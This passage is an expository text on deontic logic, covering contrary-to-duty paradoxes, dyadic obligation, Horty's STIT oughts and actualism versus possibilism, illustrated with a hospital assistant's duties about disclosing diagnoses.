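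The claim fails if the store is a plain list of positive entries. An obligation store can hold the ban on telling the insurer as O¬i, but a permission store can't hold it, because there the ban is a negation, ¬Pi, and the list has no negative entries. When the insurer asks for the diagnosis, the assistant with the obligation store concludes that disclosure is forbidden, while the assistant with the permission store can't determine whether it is. If both have instructions to go ahead unless they know of a ban, the assistant with the permission store sends the diagnosis.

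If the agents are instead told to act only on known permissions, the obligation store is inadequate. It can't hold Pe, because Pe is ¬O¬e, the negation of an obligation. It does contain the duty to inform the GP, and by axiom D a duty implies a permission, so informing the GP is permitted. But the assistant has to use either e-mail or post, and neither is itself a duty. It knows that it may use one or the other, but without a free choice principle it can't establish which of them it may use.

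Equivalence also depends on defining O and P in terms of each other. If P means strong permission, an act can be neither banned nor explicitly permitted, so a complete list of bans does not determine which acts are explicitly permitted.

### Which design is least restrictive?

The 2009 paper contradicts itself about closed-world obligation, ranking it as the least restrictive design in its analysis but calling it very restrictive in its conclusion.

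The analysis is right. Closed-world obligation permits every act the store doesn't forbid, so a design could permit more only by permitting something the hospital has banned. "Very restrictive" fairly describes closed-world permission, where each act needs its own entry to be permitted. The slip could mislead anyone who takes design advice from the conclusion. A cautious hospital that chose closed-world obligation because it was supposed to be strict would get an assistant that is permitted to give a diagnosis to anyone except the insurer.

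### Formula (3)

Listing paramedics among the people whom the assistant may inform seems a simple way to deal with the emergency. Wiegel and van den Berg offer their formula (3) as such a permission. With a for the assistant, m for the paramedic and D for "the patient has diabetes", it amounts in SDL to

P(B_a D ∧ ¬[a STIT: ¬K_m D])

or, in words, the assistant may believe that the patient has diabetes and not see to it that the paramedic stays ignorant of it. Permission to tell her would be

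P([a STIT: K_m D])

Formula (3) is weaker. It allows the assistant not to block the information, but is compatible with a ban on passing it on. In one such case, the assistant believes D and keeps quiet in every ideal world, while the patient's husband, who is standing beside the ambulance, may or may not mention the diabetes. Formula (3) is true because the assistant's silence does not guarantee that the paramedic stays ignorant. Yet telling her is forbidden, because the assistant tells her in none of these worlds.

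The two are closer when only the assistant could inform the paramedic. If its silence guarantees that she stays ignorant, it has to say something to avoid keeping her ignorant. A rule for emergencies should not depend on whether the husband is there.

Even the stronger formula fits the case badly because, like the duty to inform the GP, it puts the illness inside the scope of the operator. SDL then allows the assistant to tell the paramedic only if the patient has diabetes in at least one ideal world, so a designer who assumes everyone is healthy in ideal worlds will accidentally forbid the disclosure. Here too, the illness should be a condition of the rule.

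## Conditional duties and duties after a violation

A designer who makes the patient's illness a condition of a rule still has to decide where in the formula the condition goes. In their formula (2), Wiegel and van den Berg (2009) put it inside the obligation operator. With a for the assistant, g for the GP and S for "the patient's condition has changed", the formula amounts to

O(B_a S → [a STIT: K_g S])

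or, in words, it is obligatory that if the assistant believes that the patient's condition has changed, it sees to it that the GP knows.

Suppose the assistant reads a new blood test and comes to believe S. In SDL, it does not follow that the assistant now has a duty to inform the GP, although we would expect one. O depends only on the ideal worlds, and the assistant's belief is a fact about the actual world. Suppose the patient stays well in every ideal world, so the assistant never believes S there. The if-then sentence is true in all of those worlds because its "if" part is false, so formula (2) is true. But nobody can know about a change that never happened, so the assistant does not see to it that the GP knows of one in any of those worlds. SDL then gives the assistant a duty *not* to see to it that the GP knows.

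Formula (2) can also be true for a bad reason. Suppose a privacy rule forbids the assistant to form any belief about patients on the psychiatric ward. For those patients O¬B_a S is true, and since ¬p → (p → q) is a tautology, formula (2) follows by inheritance. By the same steps, it also follows that "it is obligatory that if the assistant believes S, it tells the insurer". An assistant could comply with formula (2) by leaving test results unread, because it would then never form the belief.

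Formula (1) in the same paper puts the condition outside the operator:

B_a(GA) → O([a STIT: A])

If the assistant believes that A is good, it ought to see to it that A. The belief now yields the duty by modus ponens. However, the paper defines G as "gratuitous", meaning not obligatory, and then mistakenly uses it here for "good". A programmer who followed the definition would oblige the assistant to bring about everything it believed it had no duty to bring about, including leaks.

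Rewriting the duty to inform as B_a S → O([a STIT: K_g S]) is an improvement, but the arrow is still the if-then of propositional logic, which allows no exceptions. If believing S is enough to create the duty, an agent that believes S has the duty even when the patient has refused to let anyone tell her GP.

### Chisholm's four sentences

Both positions for the condition cause trouble when a rule tells people what to do after they have broken another rule. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation. Roderick Chisholm's example from 1963 has four sentences:

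1. A certain man ought to go to the help of his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The four seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Let h be "he goes to help" and t "he tells them he is coming". Sentence 1 is Oh and sentence 4 is ¬h. Sentences 2 and 3 can each have the condition inside or outside the operator, which gives four combinations:

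| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(h → t) | ¬h → O¬t | The set is inconsistent |
| O(h → t) | O(¬h → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| h → Ot | ¬h → O¬t | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| h → Ot | O(¬h → ¬t) | Both of these follow |

The first row is closest to the English. In that formalization, Oh and O(h → t) yield Ot by axiom K, while ¬h and ¬h → O¬t yield O¬t by modus ponens. Axiom D rules out having both Ot and O¬t.

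The redundancy in the other rows means that the formulas fail to express the rules. In the second row, Oh by itself implies O(¬h → q) for every q. It therefore also implies the rule "if he does not go, he tells them he is coming", which is the opposite of sentence 3. In the third row, ¬h makes h → Oq true for every q, so "if he goes, he ought to burn down the neighbours' house" is as true as sentence 2.

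Giving up axiom D removes the formal contradiction. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out, the man then has a duty to tell and a duty not to tell, which leads to the same deontic explosion as the conflict over Dr Jansen's letter.

Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, think the missing element is time. In their version, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother, and ought to call ahead if she buys it. Until the matter is decided, she has a duty to visit and to call. Once she is determined not to visit, she has a duty not to call. The duties to call and not to call do not conflict, because they hold at different times.

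### The gentle murderer

In 1984, James Forrester published a paradox that timing does not help resolve. Smith must not kill Jones, but if he does, he ought to kill him gently. Let k be "Smith kills Jones" and m be "Smith kills Jones gently".

1. O¬k (the ban)
2. k → Om (the rule for killers)
3. k (he does it)
4. Om (from 2 and 3)
5. m → k (killing gently is killing)
6. Ok (inheritance, from 4 and 5)

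Line 6 contradicts line 1. The killing and its gentleness happen at the same moment, so there is no earlier duty to separate from a later one. Dropping inheritance would block line 6, but Prakken and Sergot object in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* that someone with a duty not to kill must surely be able to infer a duty not to kill by strangling.

An ordinary hospital policy has the same structure. The assistant must not disclose the diagnosis to the insurer. If it does, it must tell the patient. The assistant has disclosed the diagnosis.

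Let d be "the assistant discloses the diagnosis to the insurer" and p the patient. In DEAL, telling the patient is written [a STIT: K_p d], which implies d because people can know only what is true. If the designer puts the condition outside the operator, the assistant derives O([a STIT: K_p d]) from the leak. It then derives Od by inheritance, which contradicts the ban.

The designer might instead use n, "the assistant sends the patient a breach notice", which could be true without any breach. This removes the contradiction, but O¬d and On together yield O(¬d ∧ n), which means that the assistant ought to keep the diagnosis from the insurer and also notify the patient that it has failed to do so. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a duty to keep your promise and apologise for not keeping it.

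### Ranking the worlds

According to Prakken and Sergot, SDL fails on Forrester's case because it sorts worlds only into ideal and non-ideal. "If you kill, kill gently" means that some non-ideal worlds are better than others. Bengt Hansson in 1969 and David Lewis in 1974 developed logics that rank the worlds instead, with a two-place ("dyadic") operator:

O(p|q) is true if and only if p is true at all the best worlds where q is true.

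O(p|q) means "p is obligatory, given q". The simplest version assumes that whenever q is possible, there are best q-worlds, which is always true if there are finitely many worlds. An unconditional duty Op is O(p|q) with a tautology for q, so it depends on the best worlds overall, as in SDL.

For the hospital, four worlds are enough:

| Rank | World | d (discloses to insurer) | n (notifies patient) |
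|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | v1 | false | false |
| 2 | v2 | false | true |
| 3 | v3 | true | true |
| 4 (worst) | v4 | true | false |

In v2 the assistant has alarmed the patient about a leak that never happened. Let v4 be the actual world, where the assistant has leaked the diagnosis and told the patient nothing.

- O¬d is true, because d is false at v1, the best world.
- O(n|d) is true, because the best world with a leak is v3, and the patient gets her notice there.
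- O(¬n|¬d), the ban on false alarms, is true because the best world without a leak is v1.

All three rules and d are true at v4, so the set is consistent. The rules are also independent of one another. Swapping v3 and v4 would falsify only O(n|d), and swapping v1 and v2 would falsify only the ban on false alarms.

A ranking can also represent duties that arise when an earlier repair duty is violated. Suppose the hospital adds that an assistant that has leaked a diagnosis and not told the patient must alert the privacy officer. The designer then splits v4 into a better world, where the assistant alerts the officer, and a worse one, where it does not. Pigozzi and van der Torre contrast this with using one operator for primary duties and another for secondary ones, which would need a third operator for this new duty and a fourth for the next layer.

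The dyadic operator also improves formula (2). O([a STIT: K_g S] | B_a S) depends on the best worlds where the assistant believes S, so a duty not to believe S no longer makes the formula true.

### Two kinds of detachment

At v4, the assistant has to determine whether to send the notice now. O(n|d) is a conditional duty, and deriving an unconditional one from it is called detachment. There are two ways to do it:

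- **Factual detachment:** from q and O(p|q), infer Op.
- **Deontic detachment:** from Oq and O(p|q), infer Op.

Both kinds of detachment sound right, but an assistant that accepts both runs into Chisholm's conflict again. If it has leaked the diagnosis, and must notify the patient given a leak, then it must notify her (On). If it must not leak, and must not send a notice given no leak, then it must not send a notice (O¬n). Loewer and Belzer point out that no extension of SDL can include both kinds of detachment and remain consistent.

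The ranking validates deontic detachment. If q is true at all the best worlds, those worlds are also the best q-worlds, so whatever is true at all the best q-worlds is true at all the best worlds. Factual detachment fails. At v4, d and O(n|d) are both true, but On is false and O¬n is true because the assistant sends no notice at v1. An assistant that looked up only its unconditional duties after a leak would conclude that it ought not to notify the patient.

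The assistant therefore has to include the leak in the condition, but it can't include every fact. At v4, for example, no notice has gone out, and O(¬n | d ∧ ¬n) is true because ¬n is true at every world where d ∧ ¬n is. If the assistant included every fact, it would conclude that it ought to have done everything it did.

Prakken and Sergot detach only from settled facts, meaning facts that nobody can change any longer. Once the diagnosis has reached the insurer, v1 and v2 are no longer possible. The best world still possible is v3, so the assistant ought to send the notice. The missing notice is not settled, because the assistant can still send it. Deciding to do something does not settle it either, so someone who is determined to put up a forbidden fence still has a duty not to.

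Once the leak is a settled fact, O¬d is no longer true, because d holds at every remaining world. Attaching times to duties keeps the violated duty on record. On Monday the assistant had a duty not to disclose the diagnosis that day. It disclosed the diagnosis anyway, and on Tuesday it has a duty to notify the patient.

### What the proposals give up

Lewis's logic accepts deontic detachment but not factual detachment. Loewer and Belzer object that it cannot express what Arabella actually ought to do. It determines what she does in the most ideal worlds, which may have little bearing on her actual duties after enough lapses. Azizah al-Hibri's system allows only factual detachment. Since Arabella never buys the ticket, she never has a duty to call her grandmother in this system. Loewer and Belzer find this just as hard to accept, because she surely had that duty while she could still go.

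Peter Mott's *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) keeps the one-place O and replaces the arrow of propositional logic with a stronger conditional. This makes the four sentences consistent and independent. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several solutions that use such conditionals still imply the pragmatic oddity.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones use two operators, one for ideal duties and one for actual duties. Suppose you have decided to break a promise, though you could still keep it. In their system you have an ideal duty to keep the promise and not apologise, and an actual duty to apologise. These duties do not contradict each other because they involve different operators. According to the encyclopedia, however, "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and nobody can act on both duties at once, so it's unclear which should guide action. If the assistant followed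 only its actual duties, it could replace its duty not to leak with a duty to draft the notice just by deciding to leak. Kjos-Hanssen (2020), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, showed that one of the system's conditions on models conflicts with the others, and proposed a resolution.

Pigozzi and van der Torre describe a more recent idea, which is to weaken deontic detachment. From O¬d and O(¬n|¬d), the assistant may infer only the combined duty O(¬d ∧ ¬n), "neither leak nor send a notice". It may not infer O¬n separately, so it can accept On from factual detachment without a direct clash. This requires giving up inheritance, which would allow the assistant to infer O¬n from the combined duty.

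Chisholm's paradox may have no single solution. Saint Croix and Thomason argue that it has resisted a definitive one because it combines several separate problems. For the hospital, deriving duties from settled facts and attaching times to them seems the best of these options, because the assistant gets one instruction at a time and its earlier failure stays on record.

Somebody still has to supply the ranking, and Prakken and Sergot show that the definition constrains it very little. Suppose a holiday cottage has three rules with no exceptions: there must be no dog, if there is a dog there must be a warning sign, and there must be no sign. A tenant with a dog can't obey both rules about signs, so on a natural reading the rules are incompatible with anyone having a dog. Yet all three rules hold under a ranking in which the best worlds have neither a dog nor a sign and the best worlds with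 a dog have a sign.

The definition doesn't require second-best worlds to resemble the best ones. A person who misses a neighbour's birthday party still has to pay her taxes, but a ranking could put the worlds where she misses the party and evades her taxes above the worlds where she misses it and pays. The hospital's designer would have to check that the ranking doesn't similarly cancel the duty to inform the GP after a leak to the insurer. With ten sentence letters, the designer can have 1,024 worlds to rank.

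### White fences and seaside fences

A rule can require something different in special circumstances for two quite different reasons. Prakken and Sergot (1996), in *Contrary-to-duty obligations*, separated them with another set of cottage rules:

1. Fences are forbidden.
2. A fence that goes up anyway has to be white.
3. Cottages by the sea are allowed a fence.

Rule 2 is a contrary-to-duty obligation and rule 3 is an exception. An inland owner who puts up a white fence complies with rule 2 but still violates rule 1, and must pay any fine for that violation. Rule 1 doesn't apply by the sea, so an owner there can put up a fence without violating it or owing a fine.

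In the hospital example, the rule about notifying the patient corresponds to the white fence. The seaside exception might correspond to a rule that the assistant may disclose a diagnosis if the patient has consented in writing. Disclosing it without her consent is still a violation if the assistant notifies her afterward, but disclosing it with her consent is not a violation.

On the cottage reading, a genuine exception violates nothing. However, in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues define disobedience as intentional norm violation and count a "justified exception" as one of its four types. A hospital that wants to log violations should therefore first decide whether to include justified exceptions.

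Ranking worlds gives the right result for the white fence but not for the seaside fence. Under rule 1, none of the best worlds has a fence. If the cottage were by the sea in some of them, those would be the best seaside worlds, and because they have no fence, a seaside fence would not be permitted. The ranking can therefore satisfy rule 3 only if the cottage is not by the sea in any of the best worlds. The owner then has a duty not to have a cottage by the sea, and in the hospital version the patient ought not to consent. A designer could avoid this by restricting the ban to patients who have not consented, but would then have to write every future exception into the ban.

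Many logicians therefore handle exceptions with non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. For example, the assistant concludes that it must not disclose, then withdraws that conclusion when it learns that the patient has consented. Treating a violation the same way removes the violated duty from the conclusions, which Pigozzi and van der Torre call the drowning problem. Once a fence goes up, "if there is a fence, it must be white" would cancel "there must be no fence". This avoids the contradiction, but the program can no longer detect that anyone has broken the duty, and nothing prompts the owner to take the fence down.

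Suppose the assistant works this way and leaks a diagnosis on Monday. The leak cancels the ban and triggers the duty to notify the patient. The assistant notifies her on Tuesday, and its log now shows every duty fulfilled, just as it would for a patient who had consented. On Wednesday the insurer asks for another copy. If the program treats this request as part of the same disclosure, the ban remains cancelled, and no duty stops the assistant from sending the copy.

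## Obligations to act

In SDL, "it ought to be that the GP has the diagnosis" is true if he has it in every ideal world. The assistant may have told him in one of those worlds, a nurse in another, and the patient herself in a third. The sentence therefore doesn't specify who should tell him, or who failed if nobody does.

Moral philosophers have long distinguished an "ought" that evaluates a state of affairs from an "ought" that requires somebody to act, as Skibra (2022) describes. In *Two kinds of agent-relativity*, Humberstone (1991) separates two ways of tying a duty to an agent. What an agent should do may depend on the options open to it, or the duty may be that agent's responsibility and not somebody else's. For example, a night nurse and the assistant may both be able to send the letter, but only the assistant is responsible for sending it.

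DEAL uses its STIT operator to specify which agent is responsible, and that operator requires an exact account of what it means for an agent to see to something.

### Moments, histories and choices

STIT models replace separate worlds with a tree of moments. The tree branches only towards the future, so each moment has one past and usually several possible futures. A history is one complete path through the tree. Sentences are true or false at a moment on a history, because "the GP will read the letter tomorrow" may be true on one history through the present moment and false on another.

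At each moment, the model sorts the histories that pass through it into non-overlapping groups, separately for each agent. These groups are the agent's choices. By choosing, the agent rules out every history outside the group, but it has no control over which history inside the group comes about. The truth condition is:

[a STIT: A] is true at moment m on history h if and only if A is true at m on every history in the same choice of a as h.

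Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, give two constraints on choices. First, if two histories separate only at a later moment, no agent can choose between them now. Second, agents are independent, meaning that every combination of their available choices is possible.

Suppose the assistant can send or hold a letter while the software at the GP's practice accepts or rejects hospital mail. The numbers in the table give the value of each history.

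| | Practice accepts | Practice rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant sends | h1: GP gets the diagnosis (10) | h2: he does not (0) |
| Assistant holds | h3: he does not (0) | h4: he does not (0) |

On h1, the assistant sees to it that the letter goes out, but not that the GP gets the diagnosis, because the same choice includes h2, where he does not get it. The practice software does not see to it that he gets the diagnosis either, because its choice to accept mail includes h3, where he also does not get it. The two agents together do see to it, because a group's choice consists of the histories that its members' choices share, which here is h1 alone.

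The model also shows which agent brings about a failure. On h2 the practice software sees to it that the GP does not get the diagnosis, since he gets nothing on any history where the software rejects mail. The assistant does not see to that on h2, because sending leaves h1 open. On h3 the assistant sees to it and the software does not, and on h4 each agent guarantees the failure by itself.

### The gambling problem

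The obvious way to add obligation is to let OA be true at a moment if A is true on all the best histories through that moment. This removes one difficulty with SDL, which is that everyone may be healthy in the ideal worlds. All histories through a moment share a past, so if the patient has diabetes now, she has it on the best histories too.

"The assistant ought to see to it that A" would then be O[a STIT: A]. The philosopher John Horty argued in his 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic* that this translation is wrong. His counterexample is an agent with five dollars who can keep the money or stake it on a double-or-nothing bet:

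- gamble and win: 10
- gamble and lose: 0
- keep the money: 5

The agent gambles in the best history, which is worth 10, so O[a STIT: the agent gambles] is true, although nothing in the story obliges anyone to gamble. Bartha (2002), in *Agency and Deontic Logic*, a review of Horty's book, calls it "doubly strange" that the odds make no difference. The duty to gamble would hold even if the chance of winning were one in a million.

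The translation can also miss a duty. If keeping the money were worth 10, the agent would keep it on some of the best histories and gamble on another, so O would require neither. Yet the agent ought to keep it, because keeping it would guarantee 10 and gambling could at best equal that.

Bartha notices a flaw in the gambling example. The gambler's gain is the bookmaker's loss, so if both people count equally, every outcome is equally good. He suggests replacing the bet with a decision about whether to allow research that could lead to cheap energy or to a nuclear disaster. Horty's argument still holds with this replacement.

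### Ranking choices

An agent picks a choice and not a history, so Horty ranks choices. In the simplest version, for two choices K and K′:

K ≤ K′ if and only if no history in K is worth more than any history in K′.

K′ is strictly better than K if K ≤ K′ holds and K′ ≤ K does not. A choice is optimal if no available choice is strictly better. Horty then introduces a new operator, which for an agent with finitely many choices amounts to:

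⊙[a STIT: A] is true at m if and only if A is true on every history in every optimal choice of a.

For the gambler, neither choice is strictly better, since winning (10) beats keeping the money (5) and keeping it beats losing (0). Both choices are optimal, so he has no duty to gamble or to refrain. If keeping the money were worth 10, it would be the only optimal choice and he would have a duty not to gamble.

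The simple ranking is too cautious when several agents act at once. Suppose the assistant can send a full letter or a short one. If the practice software accepts the letter, the full version is worth 10 and the short one 7. If the software rejects it, a secretary reads it a day later, and the values are 5 and 2. The simple ranking doesn't put the full letter first, because its lowest value, 5, is below the short letter's highest, 7. Horty therefore compares choices separately for each thing the other agents might do. As *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) explains, an agent cannot influence the others' choices, so it can treat their combined choice as a state of nature, like the weather. The full letter is better in both states, so the assistant ought to send it.

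In the earlier table, sending is better than holding if the practice accepts mail, and no worse if the practice rejects it. So the assistant ought to see to it that the letter goes out, and by the same reasoning the practice software ought to accept it. But the assistant has no duty to see to it that the GP *gets* the diagnosis, because none of its choices guarantees that. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, derive as a theorem that if an agent ought to see to something, it can. In a similar example from the teaching notes *Session 10*, it ought to be that an athlete called Albert wins the medal, but winning is not in his power, so his duty is to perform as well as he can.

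This is a problem for the DEAL version of the duty to inform, O([a STIT: K_g D]), because no choice by the assistant can guarantee that a GP knows something if he might not open his mail. A designer who adopts Horty's operator should require something the assistant can guarantee, such as putting a correct letter in the outgoing mail, and give the practice its own duty to collect the letter.

Some of the earlier problems remain. *Agency and obligation*, an earlier paper of Horty's, shows that his operator is a normal modal operator, so inheritance still holds and Ross's paradox still arises. An agent also cannot have conflicting duties, because every agent with finitely many choices has at least one optimal choice, and no choice guarantees both A and ¬A. The hospital would still have to settle the conflict over Dr Jansen's letter before assigning the values.

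### Two drivers

Horty tests his definition on two drivers, here called Ann and Bob, heading towards each other on a one-lane road. They have no time to communicate, and each must either swerve or continue. They can swerve in only one direction, so they collide if both swerve or neither does.

| | Bob swerves | Bob continues |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | collision (0) | no collision (1) |
| Ann continues | no collision (1) | collision (0) |

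Swerving is better for Ann if Bob continues, and continuing is better if he swerves. Both choices are optimal, so she has no duty to do either.

Suppose Ann and Bob both continue and crash. Ann may well say afterwards that she ought to have swerved. Horty represents her judgement with a second, "orthodox" ought, which evaluates her choices given what Bob actually did. Pigozzi and van der Torre explain that this ought is used to judge an event afterwards, while the dominance ought is used to make a decision beforehand. Ann can regret continuing, but nobody can blame her for it, because swerving could have led to a collision too. Philosophers call this influence of chance on moral judgement moral luck.

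The orthodox ought would be poor advice for Ann and Bob as a pair. Given that Bob continued, Ann ought to have swerved, and vice versa. But if both had swerved, they would still have crashed.

The hospital has the same problem if the assistant and a pharmacy agent can each order a patient's insulin without seeing the other's order. The patient needs exactly one order, and none or two would be dangerous. If both agents place an order, a designer who judges them by the outcome will mark both decisions as errors, although either decision would have been correct if the other agent had waited. Retraining them this way could produce two agents that both wait. It makes more sense to judge each agent by its choice, and to use the orthodox ought in the incident report, where the aim is to find out what would have prevented the double order.

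Horty's theory also covers what groups ought to do. Ann and Bob have two optimal joint choices, and both avoid a collision, so the pair ought to see to it that they don't collide. But neither driver has an individual duty to swerve or to continue. Likewise, the two agents in the hospital are jointly obliged to place exactly one order, but neither is individually obliged to place it.

A rule can turn the joint duty into individual ones. Lyon and van Berkel describe two cyclists, Jade and Kai, riding towards each other. They avoid a collision if both keep left or both keep right. The law requires cyclists to keep left, so each has a definite duty. If both comply, they jointly see to it that they don't collide. If Kai keeps right and they crash, Jade has still done what she ought. In the insulin case, a rule that only the pharmacy agent places orders would also give each agent its own duty.

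### Professor Procrastinate

In a story by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time to do it. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it, although nothing prevents him from writing it. Horty gives the possible histories these values:

| | Writes the review | Does not write it |
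|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 10 | 0 |
| Declines | 4 | 5 |

If he declines, a less competent reviewer takes over. Writing a review anyway would waste his time, so that history has a value of 4 instead of 5.

Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Actualists hold that he ought to decline, because things would actually turn out better if he declined than if he accepted.

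Horty analyses the dispute in *Strategic Oughts* (2001), a chapter of his book, by ranking strategies, which specify what an agent does at a series of moments. If the ranking covers both of the professor's decisions, the only optimal strategy is to accept and then write, so he ought to accept, as possibilists hold. If it covers only the first decision, accepting can lead to outcomes worth 10 or 0, and declining to outcomes worth 4 or 5. Neither choice ranks above the other, so he has no duty to accept.

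That still isn't the actualist verdict, which is that he has a duty to decline. Pigozzi and van der Torre observe that looking only at the first decision treats the professor as gambling on whether he will write the review, when the story stipulates that he won't. To get the actualist verdict, one has to remove the histories where he writes it, which makes accepting worth 0 and declining worth 5.

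### Should future failures count?

The main objection to possibilism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), is that fulfilling an obligation can bring about the worst outcome. Under possibilism, the professor would still have a duty to accept even if somebody would die because the review never arrived. A friend who knew him well would also advise him to decline. The philosopher Fred Feldman replies that the best advice is not always true. If a child always does the opposite of what you tell him, and lives depend on his turning right, you should tell him to turn left.

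Possibilists also distinguish the professor's unconditional duty to accept from his conditional duty to decline given that he will not write the review. The dyadic operator yields both duties, because the best history overall is the one where he accepts and writes the review, and the best history without a review is the one where he declines.

Critics object that actualism excuses people too easily. A person can escape a duty by being unreliable, or even by intending to do the job badly. Actualism can also require serious wrongs. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today.

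A simple form of actualism also has a logical difficulty. Accepting and writing is better than any other pair of acts, but declining is better than accepting, so the professor is required both to accept and write and to decline, which he cannot do. Jackson and Pargetter keep both requirements because each comes from comparing a different set of options. As a result, a duty to accept and write no longer implies a duty to accept, although SDL, Chellas's logic and Horty's operator all allow that inference. Holly Goldman's 1976 version of actualism avoids the conflict by starting with the acts available immediately, so the professor should decline and then do whatever is best.

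Possibilism can also be too lenient. Apathetic Andy could play video games tonight and give money to charity tomorrow, but he will give the money only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer. A future in which he plays and then gives is as good as one in which he reads and then gives, so a possibilist must permit him to play, even though he will then keep the money.

Securitists take a middle position, on which an option counts only if the agent can secure it now, roughly by forming an intention that would lead it to carry the option out. The professor ought to accept if resolving today to write the review would make him write it, and decline if he would put it off whatever he resolved. Critics object that this still excuses some people because of their bad dispositions. Timmerman, who defends a hybrid view, uses a separate "practical ought" that takes an agent's shortcomings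 into account and may require her to do something wrong now to avoid doing something worse later.

For a hospital, the dispute concerns which jobs the assistant should accept. Suppose the practice asks it to check a patient's medication by Friday. It could do this better than the practice's own software, but it drops low-priority jobs when its queue is long, as it is this week. An assistant that derives duties only from settled facts, as Prakken and Sergot propose, will behave like a possibilist. It could still do the check, so its failure is not settled. It therefore accepts the job, then drops it, and the patient gets no check.

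The assistant should therefore plan around lapses that it can't prevent now. Securitism suggests trying to prevent lapses first, which a BDI agent can do naturally because its intentions are commitments. If the designer lets it reserve time for the check that later jobs can't override, it should accept the job. Otherwise it should decline and log that the better option was open, so that somebody repairs the queue. It should forecast its lapses from its past performance, not its current plans, or it could get out of any job by planning to neglect it.

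A forecast of this kind will usually be a probability. *Probabilism* proposes a solution to the dispute that leaves the future open, as a branching tree does, whereas actualists usually assume there is a definite fact about what the agent would do. With Horty's values, and assuming the professor writes nothing if he declines, accepting has the higher expected value if he is more than 50% likely to write the review.

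### Objections to the model of choice

Horty's operator does not use probabilities, which affects what the ban on giving data to the insurer covers. Suppose the assistant can send a diagnosis to a billing agent that may or may not forward it to the insurer. Sending it does not guarantee that the insurer finds out, so the assistant does not *see to it* that the insurer knows. A ban on seeing to it that the insurer knows therefore permits sending the diagnosis.

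Ranking the choices gives the assistant a duty to withhold the file only if sending it has no advantage. Suppose withholding it is worth 5, and sending it is worth 5 if the billing agent keeps it and 0 if the billing agent forwards it. Withholding is then strictly better, so the assistant has a duty to withhold. But if sending the file also speeds up the billing and is worth 6 when the billing agent keeps it, neither choice is better and the duty disappears, whether the billing agent forwards one file in a million or one in two.

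Bartha's main criticism is that each history has a single value that all agents share. This suits utilitarianism, but leaves no room for conflicts between what is good for one agent and what is good for the group. He would let the values vary between agents, and allow for outcomes that an agent cannot compare. The hospital and the insurer would need separate values, since a leak that harms the hospital's patient may save the insurer money.

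The independence of agents also restricts what can count as a choice. If two scheduling agents can each take the last free operating slot, the model must include a history on which both take it, which is impossible. The designer therefore has to describe the choices as *requesting* the slot and leave the result to the booking system.

Despite these limits, Lyon and van Berkel describe Horty's logic as the most studied deontic STIT logic. Other researchers have mechanised proofs in it and applied it to autonomous vehicles. However, deciding which STIT formulas are valid becomes much harder with more than one agent.

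The definition of a choice also leaves out what the agent knows. Suppose the assistant has ten unlabelled files, one of which is the patient's. One of its choices guarantees that the GP gets the right file, so in STIT terms the assistant can see to it that the GP gets that file. Under Horty's operator it may then be obliged to do so, even though it does not know which file to send. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen think such ignorance should excuse an agent, as it excuses a doctor who ought to stop a patient's bleeding but does not know how.

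## Duties that depend on what the agent believes

An agent may not know how to fulfil a duty, like a doctor who knows that a patient is bleeding but not how to stop it. It may also not know the facts that create the duty. In *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan describe Uma, a physician whose neighbour Sam is ill. Uma does not know this, so she has no duty to treat him until his daughter Ann tells her. The hospital assistant is in the same position as Uma before Ann tells her whenever it has a test result that it has not read.

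### Belief and knowledge

The sentence B_a p is true at a world if p is true at every world that agent a considers possible there. The usual logic of belief, KD45, keeps necessitation and has four axioms:

- **K:** B_a(p → q) → (B_a p → B_a q)
- **D:** B_a p → ¬B_a ¬p
- **4:** B_a p → B_a B_a p
- **5:** ¬B_a p → B_a ¬B_a p

Axiom D makes the agent's beliefs consistent. Axioms 4 and 5 give the agent full introspection, so it is never wrong about what it does or doesn't believe, but its beliefs about everything else may be false. The usual logic of knowledge, S5, has the same axioms for K_a and adds K_a p → p, so an agent can know only what is true.

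Introspection is a doubtful assumption about people, since someone may distrust a colleague for months before noticing it. An agent with a database can check whether a belief is stored there. Engesser and Ciabattoni accept that introspection is controversial, but defend it for artificial agents that have a consistent store of beliefs, full access to that store and a perfect ability to reason about it.

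Real databases meet only some of these conditions. If two hospitals merge their records and one entry lists a patient's blood group as AB while another lists it as O, the assistant violates D until somebody corrects the file. K and necessitation also imply that an agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs, but no table lookup can derive all those consequences.

### Three ways to trigger a rule

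Engesser and Ciabattoni write B̂_a p for ¬B_a ¬p, meaning that the agent cannot rule p out. A ban on ordering penicillin for allergic patients could then have any of three conditions:

| The ban applies if | Record lists an allergy | Record is silent | Record rules an allergy out |
|---|---|---|---|
| she is allergic | depends on the patient | depends on the patient | depends on the patient |
| the assistant believes she is | yes | no | no |
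| the assistant cannot rule it out | yes | yes | no |

The hospital cares whether the patient is actually allergic, but the assistant can act only on its records. If they contain nothing about a penicillin allergy, a ban that applies only when the assistant believes the patient is allergic lets it order the drug, while a ban that applies whenever it considers an allergy possible stops it. Possibility is the safer trigger here, but it would work poorly for the duty to inform, because the assistant can rarely rule out that a patient's condition has changed and would send the GP a letter every day.

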